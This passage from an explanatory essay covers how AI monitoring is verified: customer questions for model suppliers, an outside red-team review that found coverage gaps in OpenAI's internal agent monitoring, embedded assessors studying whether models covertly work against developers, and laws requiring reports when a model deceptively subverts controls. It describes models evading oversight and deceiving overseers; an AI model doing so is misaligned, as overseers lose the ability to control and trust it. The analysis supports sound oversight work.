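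A customer of a hosted model could copy Rakuten's arrangement and run a small open model alongside the hosted one. A probe on the small model might detect personal data or suspicious requests very well. But its readings come from the small model processing the same text, so the customer can't describe them as readings of the hosted model's activations.

If the shop rented its model, it could honestly tell its customers something like this:

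> A supplier's AI model writes our assistant's replies. The supplier tells us it monitors the model for misuse, but we cannot inspect that monitoring and have not tested it. We check every refund date against our payment records before you see it.

The shop should also ask its supplier some questions, preferably before signing the contract:

- Does the monitoring cover our traffic? Some products or data-retention settings may fall outside it.
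- What is it meant to detect? A monitor for cyberattacks won't catch false refund dates.
- What were its recall and false positive rate on traffic like ours, on which model version, and with how many test cases?
- Who receives an alarm, how quickly, and will anyone tell us?
- Will you warn us before you change the model, and re-test the monitor first?
- Which outsiders have checked your answers, and could you edit what they published?

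A supplier may refuse to give detailed error rates because they could help attackers. The shop can still test the supplier's answer about alerts. With the supplier's permission, it could plant 20 conversations of a kind the supplier has promised to report. If no alert arrives, the shop can be 95% confident that the system reports fewer than 14% of such conversations. It won't learn whether the monitor missed them or somebody failed to pass on the alarm, but either way the shop gets no alert.

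### The summer review of OpenAI's monitoring

Outside evaluators have often worked with little more access than a customer has. In June, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving replies. METR could also see the model's raw chain of thought. The list of materials in METR (2026) doesn't mention activations. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public account.

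From 21 July to 11 August, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research had much deeper access while examining OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They could read OpenAI's code, its internal documents, and the monitors' instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

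The pair found gaps in coverage. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models qualified for monitoring. If harm were ten times as common in the remaining traffic, the qualifying traffic would contain only 23% to 61% of the total harm.

OpenAI says it has since fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as of 21 July and earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, so their estimate doesn't describe the current system.

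OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed. METR had obtained better terms earlier in the year for a study of four developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals nothing sensitive, and without it readers can't tell whether the redacted material would have changed their minds. METR and Redwood expect future reviews to be more transparent.

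### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
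| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of the monitors awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer study intended for early 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

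ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. This is far more access than an API offers. Goodfire is the only one of the four firms whose remit explicitly centres on reading activations.

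The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer ran its own tests from those that use independent methods. Transluce's work is closer to a check of OpenAI's tests, although Transluce can also run its own. METR will design its own searches and experiments, which gives it a better chance of finding a failure that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. However, METR will examine only one training run, and finding no failure there would be little evidence that the others are free of failures.

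Apollo's terms for publication, which Mowshowitz's blog thezvi quotes at length, improve on those of the summer review. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

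Many researchers think that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but readers can check these restrictions in the published terms.

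In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

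The critics are right about the promise, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and never see their messages would not have ordinary access. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although he thinks the assessors are good choices and the work is worth doing. METR may be able to say a good deal about misbehaviour in one run without reading anyone's messages, but an assessor would want those messages to find out whether staff ignored alarms or worked around a monitor.

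#### An assessor that sells monitoring

Goodfire's position is awkward because it sells the kind of technology it will use at OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to the company several times over the summer, but the two sides reached no deal. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, Goodfire's managers thought staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

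Goodfire's findings may still be right, since a company that hopes to sell to several developers needs a reputation for accuracy. But reporting that activation monitoring adds little to a good text monitor would hurt Goodfire's business, and a favourable report on OpenAI could help it win more work there. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Disclosure helps readers interpret a result, but a better safeguard would be for someone other than Goodfire to test its monitor. That assessor could hold back a set of labelled training sessions, run Goodfire's monitor and a text monitor on them at the same false alarm limit, and publish both results.

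### What the legal texts require

The main laws on advanced AI models mostly require developers to assess serious risks, take measures against them, document those measures and report incidents. They do not require developers to read activations. An activation monitor can be one of the measures, but so can a text classifier.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it requires | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
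| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In application since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Documentation; for the riskiest models, also evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports | The European Commission can demand access to a model |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | A safety framework and a report on each covered model | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
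| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports on new models and incident reports | The developer discloses how far it used third parties |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, with incidents reported within 72 hours | A new state office oversees developers |

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act doesn't mention activation readings, but if they became a standard part of good evaluation, a developer might need a reason for leaving them out. The Commission can also request access to the models, including their source code, through an API or other technical means. A regulator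 may therefore be able to get activations by a route that isn't open to customers.

Developers can follow the code of practice to show that they comply. Its examples of safeguards include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and it also mentions emerging techniques, such as ways of making the chain of thought transparent. Under the code, signatories give outside evaluators access to chains of thought, where available, and to model versions with few safeguards. A developer could do all of this without training probes.

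SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, although developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first law in the United States to regulate developers of frontier models. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent its oversight. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer that overstates its monitoring could therefore break the law, even though the law doesn't require any particular monitor.

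OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian and European duties in one document. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, where the risk is that they will circumvent oversight. Whether the framework covers a particular training run or internal test depends on what those cases are.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, took a different approach. State-approved private organisations would have certified developers, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over harm. Under such a scheme, much would depend on what evidence the certifiers accepted, since one might require tests of activations while another accepted behavioural tests alone. A similar question for other state measures, such as Illinois SB 315, is whether an auditor would only confirm that a developer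 followed its own plan or also judge whether the plan's evidence was good enough.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The accord is voluntary, and neither regulators nor customers can take a company to court for breaking it. OpenAI says it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, and it presents the four November agreements as support for that commitment. Such an assessment might include an activation monitor if the company has one.

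### Can interpretability meet audit duties?

Some researchers expect interpretability to play a much larger legal role. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that auditors, certifiers and insurers need evidence about what causes a model's behaviour, and that tests of outputs can't provide it. They propose designing models to provide this evidence. Tamper-proof logs would link each decision to the internal components behind it. Certifiers could repeat standard interventions on every new version to check that those components still worked the same way. Buyers could write such requirements into their contracts.

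The argument is strongest when two models behave the same in every test but might behave differently elsewhere. An auditor who knew the cause of the good behaviour could predict more than an auditor who had seen only the test results. Amodei has the same hope for a scan before release.

The argument is much weaker as an account of existing legal duties. For traceability, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. These rules will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. A useful record would contain the time, the model version, the input, the output, any alarm and what the staff did about it. Linking each decision to the model's internal components goes well beyond such a record.

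Storing activations would also be expensive. At 4,000 two-byte numbers per token, a million 2,000-token conversations would take up 16 terabytes for one layer alone, and an auditor would still need the numbers interpreted. Keeping the text and the exact model version is far cheaper, and someone with access to the model can compute the activations later if an investigation needs them.

Sengupta and colleagues suggest that a regulator could inspect a model's components to confirm that its decisions comply with anti-discrimination rules. A more direct test would be to run 1,000 job applications through the system twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and count how many decisions change. If 60 decisions change, the company has a problem even if nobody can find a "nationality" feature in the model. Finding such a feature doesn't prove discrimination if no decisions change, because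 the model may recognise nationality without using it. Internal evidence could help engineers find the cause of the 60 changes and check that a repair works on other applications.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems. The explanation must be clear and meaningful and cover the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant would struggle to use a list of active SAE features, and a fluent description from an NLA might be false. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call it "explanation theater", a persuasive account that fails under scrutiny. They also acknowledge that the field lacks standard benchmarks, that several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and that the most detailed methods don't yet scale to frontier models. An auditor who accepted internal explanations as proof of compliance could therefore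 easily approve a false account.

Internal evidence might matter more for one duty in SB 53. A developer must report certain incidents in which a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, so the developer has to decide whether the model was deceptive or made an error. Activation readings could provide a lead, as they did when Claude reported 491 instead of the tool's 492, but they rarely settle the question. A developer that waited to prove intent from activations might never report an incident, so it is safer to decide from the model's actions and include the readings as supporting evidence.

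### Liability for accuracy claims

A company can get into legal trouble over a detector even if no law required it to have one, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about any product. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for recognising AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests found an accuracy of only 53% on general-purpose text. Guessing would score 50% on a test set with equal numbers of human and AI texts.

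Workado had said that its model was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC it had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing effectively. The tool might have done well on academic text and still failed on the text that customers gave it. This is a distribution shift, a problem familiar to anyone who has built a probe, and customers could not have learned of it from the 98% figure.

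Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The company may make claims about such a product's effectiveness only if they are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them, which it must keep. The order binds only Workado and concerns a text detector, but a company that sells activation monitors would be wise to meet the same standard. If it advertises 93% recall to a bank after testing only on coding sessions, its evidence has the same gap that the FTC alleged in Workado's.

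Anyone could buy Workado's tool and test it, but outsiders can't test a monitor inside a developer's own training system, so a regulator has to ask the developer for evidence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on the day the company announced its four assessors, shows how difficult that can be. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

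California is suing OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation it proves, court orders, and the surrender of any unlawful profits. OpenAI says, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

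If the case reaches trial, the most useful evidence about monitoring will probably be ordinary facts such as which runs the monitors covered on a given day, what alarms they raised, who saw those alarms, and what OpenAI was telling the public at the time. None of this can be learned from a probe's AUROC. A developer that keeps dated records of coverage, tests and responses can provide this evidence and show an assessor or a court which of its public statements were true when it made them.
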